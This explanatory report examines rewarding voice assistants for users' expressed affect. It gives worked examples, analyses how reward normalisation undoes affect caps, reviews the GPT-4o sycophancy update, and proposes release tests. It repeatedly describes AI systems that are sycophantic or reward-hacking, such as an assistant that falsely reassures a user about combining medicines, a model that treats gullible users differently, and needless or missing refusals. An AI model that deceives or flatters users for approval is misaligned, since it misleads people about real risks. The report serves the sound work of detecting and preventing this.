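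Many false beliefs are hard to check. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs most often concerned what other people thought or felt, and a reviewer can't look up whether, for example, a user's former partner still cares about them. But a reviewer can judge whether the assistant claimed to know something it couldn't have known, and penalise that claim even if the user was grateful for it.

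An ordinary reward model may not catch these cases either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited responses likely to undermine a user's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each. They selected the replies that scored highest on a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not substantially change the share of replies likely to undermine the user's judgment. The software that classified the replies made some errors, but the result gives a developer little reason to assume that general preference training will correct the mistakes in check-ins.

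### Whose judgment should count

Even a well-informed user may judge the same response differently after a day, a month and ten years. BITE records immediate and later ratings but does not specify which are correct, so a developer who trains on them has to decide.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging from the standpoint of a later preference state. They describe a person's preferences as a state θ that changes over time, partly under the influence of the AI system. Let τ be the whole course of events, including what the person came to believe and want, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at a chosen final time *T*. The system meets the condition they call reflective endorsement if

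D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

*D* measures how dissatisfied the person is with those events when looking back from time *T*. *D* is high if they would prefer some readily available alternative and low if they stand by what happened. The designer sets ε, the amount of dissatisfaction to allow. Under this condition, the irritated "Oh, great" counts only if the user would still object at time *T*.

The result depends on *T*, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. The user who missed the college deadline may groan during the call, feel grateful on Friday and regret applying after a miserable first year. By then the user is mostly judging the college. A sensible choice for *T* is when the user has learned the facts that bear on the assistant's answer, which here is soon after Friday.

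A designer could avoid choosing by requiring a response to satisfy every preference the person might have. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar rule from earlier research, which accepts a system's behaviour only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by all of those preferences. They argue that a system following this rule would often do nothing. The medicines warning could fail the test because, for a moment, the user would rather not have heard it.

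Deferring to the later user creates a different problem, because the assistant may have helped shape that user's preferences. If an assistant tells someone for months that pharmacists exaggerate the risks of combining medicines, that person may come to sincerely approve of every false reassurance. A past choice can have a similar effect without any persuasion. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, so a user who combined the medicines may defend the advice partly to defend the decision.

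Kanwal and Tran therefore add further conditions. One, epistemic integrity, requires that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The assistant that disparages pharmacists fails this condition, no matter how satisfied its users are. Another, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast preferences may diverge from what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The paper leaves designers to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits, so a developer cannot simply calculate whether an assistant complies.

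A developer can roughly test whether an assistant changes what its users accept by randomly assigning them to different versions for several months, then asking all of them to judge the same recorded exchange. If 90 per cent of one version's users approve of a reassurance in it and only 40 per cent of another's do, at least one version has had this effect. The test cannot show which group is right, so someone still has to check the facts.

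Critics can also call this approach paternalistic. A user who says "Just set the reminder" has stated a preference, and a developer who trains the assistant to satisfy a wiser future version of that user overrides it. Some people may also want an assistant to make decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high approval in their data could reflect a robust desire to defer, and Anthropic points out that users usually asked for the scripts and verdicts they received.

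One reply to the charge of paternalism is that people's immediate wishes sometimes rest on false information, and that correcting it respects their aims. Kanwal and Tran note that medicine and public health already treat misinformation and addiction as legitimate reasons to intervene, and that medical ethics distinguishes autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. Their condition on beliefs covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. A user who is warned about two medicines is also still free to take them. The charge is much stronger against an assistant that refuses to set the antibiotic reminder after the user has heard the correction and asked again.

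A user's later judgment deserves more weight than their first reaction if it differs because they have learned something relevant, but not if only their mood has changed. Someone who wanted company after a miserable day may call the conversation a waste of time a week later, but they knew what they wanted that evening and got it. Earlier wishes can count too. Suppose a language learner asks at the first lesson to have every mistake corrected, sighs at the corrections, and is glad of them a month later. The developer can then weigh two considered judgments, the original request and the later approval, against the sigh.

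## Limiting how much affect can count

A developer who has both a user's later judgment and the sound of the user's voice must decide how much each should count. Ignoring the voice would be safest for the medicines warning, but the developer would lose the quickest evidence of misheard requests, long pauses and brusque answers. The alternative is an affect cap, meaning any rule that limits how much expressed affect can change the total reward.

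The table lists six caps. In the formulas, *a* is the affect score for a reply and *j* is the later judgment of it, both from −1 to +1. The weight *w* is between 0 and 1.

| Cap | Reward or rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed weight | w·a + (1 − w)·j | Published, including for affect |
| Clipping or a saturating curve | w·clip(a, −c, +c) + (1 − w)·j | Published for other rewards |
| Floor under affect | Highest average j, with average a at or above θ | Published for other rewards |
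| Zero weight on hard turns | (1 − w)·j on hard turns, w·a + (1 − w)·j elsewhere | Design reasoning, with a published relative |
| Review trigger | Reward from j only, and a review if a falls below τ | Design reasoning |
| Same-content comparison | a minus the average a of replies with the same content | Published for the assistant's voice, not the user's |

### A small fixed weight

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest warning about the medicines scores −0.6 on affect and +0.8 on later judgment, while the false reassurance scores +0.5 and −0.7. The warning's reward minus the reassurance's is

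−1.1w + 1.5(1 − w) = 1.5 − 2.6w

Honesty wins when *w* is below 0.58, so a developer might think that equal weights are safe. But affect arrives after every turn, and later judgments are usually missing. If the developer observes them in only 10 per cent of cases and counts the rest as zero, their average contribution shrinks to a tenth. The difference becomes

−1.1w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.15 − 1.25w

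Honesty now earns the higher expected reward only when *w* is below 0.12. The limit would be lower if users who heed the warning never reported back. If a tenth of the reassured users gave judgments and none of the others did, it would fall to 0.06.

Dividing each observed judgment by 0.10 restores the limit of 0.58, but it makes training much noisier because one case in ten then has a judgment of +8 or −7 and the rest have none. Training is steadier with a reward model that predicts the missing judgments, provided its predictions are good on hard turns.

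Reducing the weight on affect may also change behaviour less than the developer expects. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Brevity was much easier to learn, and when they cut its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long answers on a hard competition test changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Sounding soothing is probably easier to learn than knowing which medicines interact, so an affect reward could dominate in the same way.

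A developer also can't safely copy a weight from another system. Feng and colleagues' booking assistant, LUSTER, adds an affect reward to a weighted success reward, and they found that the best balance between the two depended on the underlying language model.

### Clipping and saturating curves

Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the developer clips affect to the range from −0.2 to +0.2, the warning scores −0.2 and the reassurance +0.2. With later judgments in 10 per cent of cases, the difference is

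−0.4w + 0.15(1 − w) = 0.15 − 0.55w

This raises the limit on *w* from 0.12 to 0.27. Mild reactions still count in full, so the assistant can learn from a slight improvement in an ordinary exchange.

The best evidence for bounded rewards comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward. They trained a small text model against a reward model and had a larger model compare its replies with those it gave before this training. With the raw reward, the score kept rising while the replies became nearly worthless, winning only 0.1 per cent of comparisons after an adjustment for length. The method Fu and colleagues recommend subtracts the score of a reference reply and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

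r = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

The reward rises fastest near the reference and levels off towards 1. The model trained this way won 70.8 per cent of comparisons.

Developers should set the limits for reward clipping before training begins and keep them fixed. When Fu and colleagues clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average, the model won no comparisons, but a fixed ceiling helped. The moving limits probably failed because the running average rises with the policy's scores, which raises the limits too.

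The sigmoid would hardly cap affect if applied unchanged. If the reference reply scores 0, the warning gets 0.35 and the reassurance 0.62. The curve is nearly straight over so short a range, so it shrinks the original gap of 1.1 to 0.27, about what a weight of one quarter would give. A steeper curve such as 0.2·tanh(a/0.2) levels off where the clip does and gives almost the same limit on *w*.

Both methods lose information about delivery. If a brusque warning scores −0.6 and a considerate one −0.3, clipping sets both to −0.2, and the steeper curve leaves a difference of less than 0.02. Neither method can reverse the order of two scores. In the work by Fu and colleagues, the reward model's preferences tracked an outside judge fairly well until they became very high, so flattening the top of the range removed the unreliable part. But on a hard turn, affect misleads at ordinary values, and clipping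 leaves the reassurance ahead unless another part of the reward outweighs the difference.

### The order of clipping and normalising

Normalising rewards, a common training step, can undo the clip. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, does this as LUSTER does, by subtracting the average for a group of replies and dividing by their standard deviation, or spread. Developers who combine several rewards sometimes normalise each one separately to put them on the same scale.

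| Processing of the affect score | Warning | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Clip | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Divide by the spread | −1 | +1 |
| Clip, then divide by the spread | −1 | +1 |
| Divide by the spread, then clip | −0.2 | +0.2 |

With two candidates, dividing by the spread of their rewards keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains. The scores therefore become −1 and +1 whether or not the developer clipped the rewards first. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation and gives −0.71 and +0.71, but the problem is the same.) If the developer then adds the result to later judgments that have not been divided this way and are available in 10 per cent of cases, the honest reply wins only when *w* is below 0.07. A developer who clipped affect, calculated a limit of 0.27 and cautiously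 chose 0.2 would be training the assistant to reassure people.

The cap must therefore come after the last division by the group's spread. This order restores the limit of 0.27, but it still turns a trivial difference, such as that between 0.01 and 0.02, into the largest difference the clip allows. It is better to divide affect by a fixed number, such as its typical spread in data collected before training, and then clip it.

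Normalising the total is even more dangerous. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when software adds the rewards first and divides the sum by its spread, the weight on each part changes. For affect, the effective weight is

w · (spread of a) / (spread of the total)

When neither reply has a later judgment, the total is *w·a* and its spread is *w* times the spread of *a*, so the effective weight is 1 however small *w* is. Suppose the developer has later judgments for both replies in 10 per cent of groups and for neither in the rest. If *w* is below 0.58, the warning scores +1 in the judged groups and −1 in the others. Its average is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and no weight above zero protects honesty in this arrangement.

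Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately and then apply the weights. This kept models closer to their constraints in a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics. Liu and colleagues do the same, then normalise the sum over the whole training batch. That last step doesn't weaken a cap, because it divides every reply's total by the same number. If both affect and later judgment are normalised this way, the limit on *w* in the medicines example is 0.09, or 0.33 if the developer clips affect to ±0.2 after normalising it.

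However, normalising each reward separately without then weighting them would defeat the purpose of an affect cap, which is meant to make the rewards contribute unevenly. *MO-GRPO* (2025) presents separate normalisation as a way to make all rewards contribute evenly. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) adds that summing normalised rewards still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting preferences can interfere with one another in the sum.

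Removing the division altogether also preserves a clip, but it can cause other failures. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a small model learning to use software tools, the model learned to choose the right tools but never produced the required format. Developers should check that every part of the reward still improves after such a change.

### A floor under affect

A constraint treats affect as a requirement to meet, so that the assistant gains nothing by pleasing users further once they sound content enough. The developer maximises average later judgment while keeping average affect at or above a floor, θ. The usual method trains the policy on

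average j + μ · (average a − θ)

where μ is a multiplier that cannot fall below zero. Training raises μ while affect is below the floor and lowers it once affect is above.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied constraints of this kind to GPT-2, a small early language model, as it continued everyday written conversations. The researchers used two rewards, one for resembling the wording of a human reply and one for matching its intent. For each, they looked for the value beyond which a higher reward went with lower overall quality. Models trained to reach those values without drifting far from the original model did better than models trained on a fixed weighting of the two rewards. One such method also stayed more stable than fixed weights when training ran three times as long. The researchers measured quality by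 averaging other automatic scores, not by collecting human ratings.

Setting the thresholds 10 per cent too high or too low made the models worse. A floor also doesn't stop a score from rising. In one version, the intent score rose past its useful point, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this slightly hurt the final result. Holding the score at a target avoided the problem. With either a floor or a target, the developer needs some access to the true objective to find the right value. For a voice assistant, that means later judgments or checked answers.

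A floor that is too high forces the assistant to be dishonest. If the policy gives the warning with probability *p*, average affect on the medicines question is 0.5 − 1.1*p*. To meet even a floor of zero, the policy can give the warning at most 45 per cent of the time.

Averaging affect over all turns makes the conflict harder to see but doesn't remove it. Suppose 2 per cent of turns resemble the medicines question, and users average +0.2 on the others. If the assistant always gives the warning, overall affect is 0.184. If the floor is 0.20 and the assistant can't make ordinary turns more pleasant, it can meet the floor only by giving the warning in no more than 27 per cent of the turns that call for it. The developer should therefore calculate the floor from ordinary turns only.

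It also makes sense to cap μ. In the medicines example, the warning scores higher as long as μ is below 1.36, or below 0.136 if only a tenth of later judgments are available. Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers between 0 and 1 for stability. A cap of 1 would be low enough in the first case but far too high in the second. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests changes to images and puts more weight on variety when its suggestions are too alike. The designers capped that weight because too much pressure for variety could make the model invent objects.

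Later work makes constraints easier to specify. Girgis and colleagues state each constraint as a rate, so a developer could require that no more than 5 per cent of ordinary turns leave the user sounding annoyed. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) notes that fixed weights give a single trade-off and can't enforce a threshold, but multipliers that adjust during training can.

For hard turns, it is safer to constrain harm. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a reward that combines engagement, emotion and safety, with a separate limit on expected harm. For the medicines, the limit could apply to the share of answers that contradict a database of drug interactions. The assistant could then try to sound kind, but only within that limit.

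### Zero weight on hard turns

A developer can also ignore affect wherever the right response is likely to displease. Liu and colleagues tested the nearest published method, a conditioned reward in which a short answer earned the reward for brevity only if it was also correct. On the competition test, this raised accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. They intended to give up some brevity, the easier goal, for correctness, the more important one.

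Applying that rule directly to affect would backfire because affect scores can be negative, while brevity scores never were. If only correct replies receive their affect score, the warning gets −0.6 and the false reassurance gets 0, so the warning scores lower because it is correct. Rescaling affect to run from 0 to 1 solves this, since the warning then gets 0.2 and the reassurance still gets 0.

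To give affect zero weight on hard turns, the developer needs to know which questions are hard, but not which reply is correct. As with check-ins, the software should identify hard turns from the user's question. If it used the assistant's replies instead, the reassuring reply would keep its +0.5, and with later judgments in 10 per cent of cases, the honest reply would score higher only when *w* is below 0.23.

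Even a good detector can fail badly on one kind of question. Suppose it finds 95 per cent of hard turns, but most of the ones it misses are about herbal remedies. The policy can then learn to reassure people about herbs while warning them about tablets. Williams and colleagues trained a model that similarly learned to treat gullible users differently. Measuring the detector's accuracy on each topic is more informative than measuring only its overall accuracy.

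Habits from ordinary turns may also carry over to hard ones. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer, for example, became less accurate on factual questions. An assistant rewarded for pleasing people when they ask about timers and recipes might become more agreeable when they ask about medicines. Removing affect from the reward on hard turns is therefore not enough, and another part of the reward has to favour the right answer.

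### Distress as a reason to review

Under the strictest cap, affect never enters the reward. When a user sounds distressed, the software sends the conversation to a reviewer, whose verdict on the reply can be used in training. This is sensible for rare and serious failures, but affect can still influence training by determining which replies get reviewed.

Suppose the assistant loses 1 point whenever a reviewer faults its response. User distress triggers review of 80 per cent of warnings but only 5 per cent of reassurances. Reviewers wrongly fault 10 per cent of the warnings they see and correctly fault 90 per cent of the reassurances. The average penalty is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 for a warning and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for a reassurance. Training would push the assistant towards the reassurance, even though the reviewers were right nine times out of ten and the reward contained no affect score.

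Dividing each penalty by the chance of review corrects this, giving 0.10 for the warning and 0.90 for the reassurance. This correction works only if every kind of reply has some known chance of review, which is another reason to review a random sample of conversations.

### Comparing replies with the same content

A developer can also use affect only to choose between ways of giving the same answer, by subtracting from each reply's affect score the average for all candidate replies with the same content. If a brusque warning scores −0.6 and a considerate one −0.3, and the two are equally common, their adjusted scores are −0.15 and +0.15. The false reassurance is the only candidate with its content, so its adjusted score is 0 however pleased the user sounds.

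*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Arora, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a comparison of this kind to train a spoken assistant. Its emotion reward measures how closely the emotion in the assistant's voice, not the user's, matches that of the person who spoke at the same point in a recorded telephone conversation. The system produced ten spoken versions of each text reply. If the gap between the closest match and the most distant one was large enough, the researchers paired them and trained the model to prefer the closest. Because both versions had the same words, the preference could not reward a change in content.

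Arora and colleagues ranked several systems by how well their emotion matched the human recordings. Training on the emotion reward alone improved the model's average rank from 2.29 to 1.98, where lower is better. Adding rewards for meaning, sound quality and intelligibility worsened the rank to 3.00, although the model still improved on the other measures. The researchers attribute this to competition between the rewards, since the judge of meaning may give higher scores to safe, generic replies that leave less room for emotion. They combined the rewards by pooling the training examples and did not model the trade-offs explicitly. Their result shows that a useful signal about delivery can be lost when rewards are combined, even when it can't corrupt the content.

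Requiring identical wording is the safest way to check that two replies have the same content, but it lets the assistant change only its voice, and a considerate warning usually needs different words. If software is used to judge which paraphrases have the same content, training will favour the softest version that the software accepts, so the developer should keep testing the replies on listeners.

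A real user hears only one version, so the developer also has to either simulate reactions to the others or randomly assign approved versions to different users and compare their average reactions.

### Does a low weight only slow the drift?

If the weight on affect is below the limit, training improves the assistant rather than merely making it deteriorate more slowly. In the medicines example with later judgments in 10 per cent of cases, the limit is 0.12. Suppose the policy starts by giving the warning 80 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues use an idealised formula in which β is the strength of training. Under that formula, a weight of 0.15, which is above the limit, lowers the warning's probability to 77 per cent when β is 4 and to 47 per cent when β is 40. A weight of 0.05, which is below the limit, raises it to 99 per cent when β is 40.

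The critic is right about questions for which later evidence never arrives. The limit for those questions is zero, so any positive weight on affect eventually favours the more pleasing answer. A single limit for the whole assistant hides this, so a developer should calculate one for each kind of hard turn and set the weight to zero where evidence is missing.

Experiments with bounded rewards also support part of the objection. When Fu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the share of comparisons it won fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward, but only to about 0.62 with the sigmoid-bounded reward. Slowing the decline has some value because it gives a developer more time to notice the problem and stop training.

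A very low weight discards real complaints. At a weight of 0.05, a considerate warning that scores −0.3 earns only 0.015 more reward than a brusque one that scores −0.6, and noise in the emotion classifier could easily obscure that difference. If later judgments concern only whether the advice was right, the assistant may remain unpleasant even though its advice is accurate.

Raising the overall weight would be the wrong response, because it would also favour the false reassurance. The same-content comparison avoids this problem. With its adjusted scores, and later judgments in 10 per cent of cases, even the brusque warning scores higher than the false reassurance at any weight below 0.5, compared with 0.12 for raw affect. A developer can therefore give complaints about delivery about four times as much weight without rewarding the false reassurance more than the warning.

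## Testing whether the reward serves the user

A developer can calculate a safe weight for affect only by assuming how users will react and how often later judgments will arrive. Those assumptions may be wrong, so both the reward and the model trained on it need testing before release. The usual tests of a new model can miss problems with the reward, as OpenAI found in April 2025 after adding one based on users' ratings.

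### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

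The offline tests, which use prepared questions instead of live users, generally had good results. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and now calls this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

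The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was checking the model against much the same signal it had just added to the reward. A developer would make the same mistake by training an assistant on how users sound and then checking whether they sound happier.

The case is only indirect evidence about affect rewards, because the signal came from button presses rather than voice. OpenAI also calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed. An affect reward might have a stronger influence because it arrives after every turn.

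In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second, it committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases. These changes address the failure directly, but long-term satisfaction is still a risky target because users who never discover they were misled can stay satisfied.

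### A standard for the right response

Testers need a written standard, or they will disagree about which of two replies serves the user better. The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models are a useful starting point.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires that the facts in an answer stay the same whatever opinion the user expresses. It also rules out white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model should admit that it can't predict her response and offer to talk about rebuilding trust, rather than assure the user that she will. The model may also push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision. An assistant that followed this rule would question a request for a reminder to take leftover antibiotics, then set the reminder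 if the user asked again.

The same rules forbid the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or forming a relationship that undermines the user's desire for human company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI revised the rules again in August 2026, partly to clarify how a model should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

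*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", which is very close to the standard of reflective interest. Askell and colleagues also want people to leave conversations feeling better off, but this is harder to use as a test because the user who heard the medicines warning may well leave feeling worse.

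OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the company's published rules, and an affect reward is an obvious way for this to happen. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how a model behaves from evidence about the developer's process, and finds significant gaps in the available evidence. Someone approving an affect reward should ask for both kinds, meaning the test results and a record of how the developer calculated the reward.

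### Building the test set

The first step is to collect routine and hard turns and write two replies to each, one honest and one pleasing. The examples in OpenAI's rules are a good model for this, because many of them pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one on a question where the choice is difficult. For the medicines question, the two replies could be:

- "Please don't take those two together. A pharmacist can suggest something safe for your headache tonight."
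- "You should be fine with those two together. They'll help you sleep through that headache tonight."

The pleasing reply and the one the user would endorse on reflection both have 16 words. The tester should record them in the same synthetic voice, at the same speed and with the same warmth, so that a preference for one can't come from its length or delivery. For a routine request such as a recipe, the pleasing reply might praise the user's taste and leave out a fiddly step.

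Hard turns should include unwelcome news, corrections, admissions of ignorance and safety refusals. They should also include cases where the agreeable reply is correct, such as when a user's doctor has prescribed antibiotics for a bacterial infection. Without these, a reward that favoured contradicting everyone would get a perfect score. Before anyone calculates a reward, reviewers should use checked facts and, for safety refusals, a written policy to decide which reply is right. The developer should keep part of the test set away from the people tuning the reward, who could otherwise adjust the reward until it passed.

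An affect reward scores the user's voice, so the tester also needs spoken reactions to each reply. The tester could recruit people, ask them to imagine the situation, play each person one of the two replies, chosen at random, and record what they say next. The tester must tell them afterwards which replies were false. People will probably react less strongly to an imagined headache than to a real one, so the test may understate the problem.

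Comparing two replies by their voice scores takes many listeners. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the tester needs about 98 listeners for each reply to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between their average scores. For 1,000 pairs, that is about 196,000 recordings. The tester could use fewer recordings by training a reward model to predict the voice score from the reply, using it on every pair, and checking its predictions against listeners on a sample that includes plenty of hard turns.

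### Checking each kind of turn

The second step is to see which reply the reward prefers, and how often this matches the later judgment of informed users or reviewers. The results might look like this:

| Kind of turn | Number of turns | Reward agrees with later judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 765 | 85% |
| Hard | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 795 | 79.5% |

On hard turns, the reward scores the wrong reply higher 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Overall agreement is still 79.5 per cent because nine in ten turns in the test are routine. If hard turns made up only 2 per cent of the test, as they might in ordinary use, overall agreement would rise to 83.9 per cent with the same reward.

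Tuning the reward to improve average agreement can lower agreement on hard turns. If a change raised agreement on routine turns to 88 per cent but cut it to 10 per cent on hard turns, the overall figure would rise to 80.2 per cent, and a developer who watched only that figure would keep the change.

A score for "hard turns" averages over different kinds of turn, and a reward might do well on corrections but badly on refusals. If each kind is scored separately, a measured agreement of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way with 25 pairs per kind, and about 6 points with 200.

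Agreement also ignores the size of the preference, which matters because training responds to it. Suppose the reward prefers the honest reply in 60 per cent of corrections, by 0.1 on average, and the pleasing reply in the other 40 per cent, by 0.8. The average difference is

0.60 × 0.1 − 0.40 × 0.8 = −0.26

so the overall push is towards pleasing people, even though the reward is right more often than not. The tester should therefore report the average difference for each kind of turn as well as the agreement. Both figures should use the total reward exactly as the training software calculates it, after any clipping and normalising and with later judgments missing as often as they really will be.

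Published scores for whole models have the same limitation. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with the company's rules in 72 per cent of a set of test scenarios and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. That is an improvement, but readers can't tell from the overall percentages whether a model still gives way to users who are wrong. OpenAI also breaks the results down by section of its rules and tests sycophancy separately.

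### Training with and without affect

The third step is to train two models that differ only in whether the reward includes affect, because a reward can look harmless on prepared pairs and still teach the policy something the pairs weren't written to test. Both should start from the same model and train on the same conversations for the same number of steps, with each run lasting at least as long as the real training will. The developer should repeat the comparison with several random seeds because results can vary between runs.

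Giving weight to affect also weakens the rest of the reward, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. A third model can help separate this effect from that of the affect scores themselves. Its reward uses the same weights, but the developer shuffles the affect scores so that each reply gets the score from an unrelated conversation. If this model also corrects fewer false beliefs, the weaker main reward or the added noise is at least part of the cause. Any further decline in the model trained on real affect scores comes from what it learned from users' voices.

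The tester then compares the models on several measures.

| Measure | Test | Result that counts against affect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Questions with checkable answers, asked in neutral and in sad voices | More wrong answers |
| Correction of false beliefs | The same question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user | Answers that move towards the opinion |
| Justified refusals | Requests that a written policy says to decline | Fewer refusals |
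| Needless refusals | Harmless requests that sound risky | More refusals |
| Hindsight ratings | Ratings by people who have seen the outcome | Lower ratings |

Ordinary knowledge tests can't replace tests of whether the reward serves the user, because models trained to sound warmer did about as well as before on most knowledge tests but made more errors elsewhere. Raters shouldn't know which model produced each reply.

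Refusals of dangerous requests and refusals of harmless ones need separate counts. Suppose the model without affect refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and 15 of 100 harmless ones, while the model with affect refuses 85 and 5. A developer who counted only refusals of harmless requests would report a large improvement, although the model with affect also helps with ten more dangerous requests.

Detecting a small decline takes many questions. If the first model corrects 90 per cent of false beliefs and the second corrects 87 per cent, the tester needs about 1,770 questions per model for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers to each one usually reduces that number.

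The final comparison should use the whole update that the developer plans to release, since OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial individually. The developer should also consider asking someone outside the company to run part of the test, because an outsider has less reason to want the release to go ahead and hasn't spent months tuning the reward. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy and other behaviours.

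### Repeating the tests after release

Test results from before the release gradually stop applying. New users may be more polite or more anxious than the people in the test, and existing users may learn that complaining makes the assistant back down. Further training also changes the policy, and the assistant may start to please people in ways that the prepared pairs don't cover, so the tester should regularly add pairs based on its recent replies.

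The developer can learn the most by keeping a small random group of users on the version trained without affect, then comparing hindsight ratings and checked facts between the two groups for months. Without such a group, the developer couldn't tell whether a fall in ratings came from training on affect or from a change in who is calling. If tests before release show that the affect version is clearly more dangerous, the developer shouldn't release it even for comparison.

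Testing a new version on recorded requests can give an earlier warning. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a check that used de-identified conversations, broadly representative of recent use, to estimate how often safety-relevant behaviours would occur. The developer of a voice assistant could run last month's questions about medicines through a new version and check the answers against a database. This test can reveal false reassurance, but not how users would have sounded on hearing the new answers.

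The developer must also be able to withdraw a version quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Such monitoring may miss a soothing lie, so the developer still needs to review a random sample of conversations with satisfied users.

### When to stop a release

The clearest sign of failure is that users sound happier while their hindsight ratings stay flat or fall. Other signs are easier to overlook:

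- Users repeat themselves more often but sound no more annoyed, which suggests that the assistant is soothing them through its mistakes.
- Warnings become rarer on one topic or for one group of users, while the overall rate hardly changes.
- Replies increasingly end with praise or with a hook to keep the user talking. OpenAI reduced phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in a ChatGPT model in March 2026, though it didn't say what had caused them.

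High trust and frequent return visits don't show on their own that the reward serves the user. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which participants found sycophantic replies more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to the AI that gave them.

The person approving the reward should write down the results that would stop a release before seeing any of them, because it is hard to reject a model that users like. Any one of these should be enough:

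- On average, the total reward prefers the pleasing reply to the right one on any kind of hard turn.
- The model trained with affect gives more dangerous advice, or refuses fewer dangerous requests, than the model trained without it.
- Its hindsight ratings are lower, however much better its immediate ratings are.
- The tests can't rule out a decline in accuracy or in corrections larger than a limit set beforehand.
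- Expert testers report that something seems wrong, and nobody has yet found out what.

The fourth rule prevents a small test from passing a bad model. Suppose each model answers 400 questions that contain a false belief. The model without affect corrects the belief in 90 per cent of them, and the model with affect does so in 88 per cent. The difference could easily be chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. If the developer had decided to accept a fall of at most 3 points, the model with affect hasn't passed, and the developer needs a larger test.

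Dangerous errors need a stricter limit. Even if the assistant gives no false reassurance in 300 test questions about medicines, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that answers 100,000 such questions a month would give 1,000 false reassurances a month. To lower the plausible maximum to 0.1 per cent, the tester would need about 3,000 questions without a failure.

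A developer can sometimes keep affect in the reward after a failed test. If the model fails only on questions about medicines, the developer can give affect zero weight on those questions and train again. The new model has to pass every test, including those the old one passed, because habits learned on routine turns can carry over.
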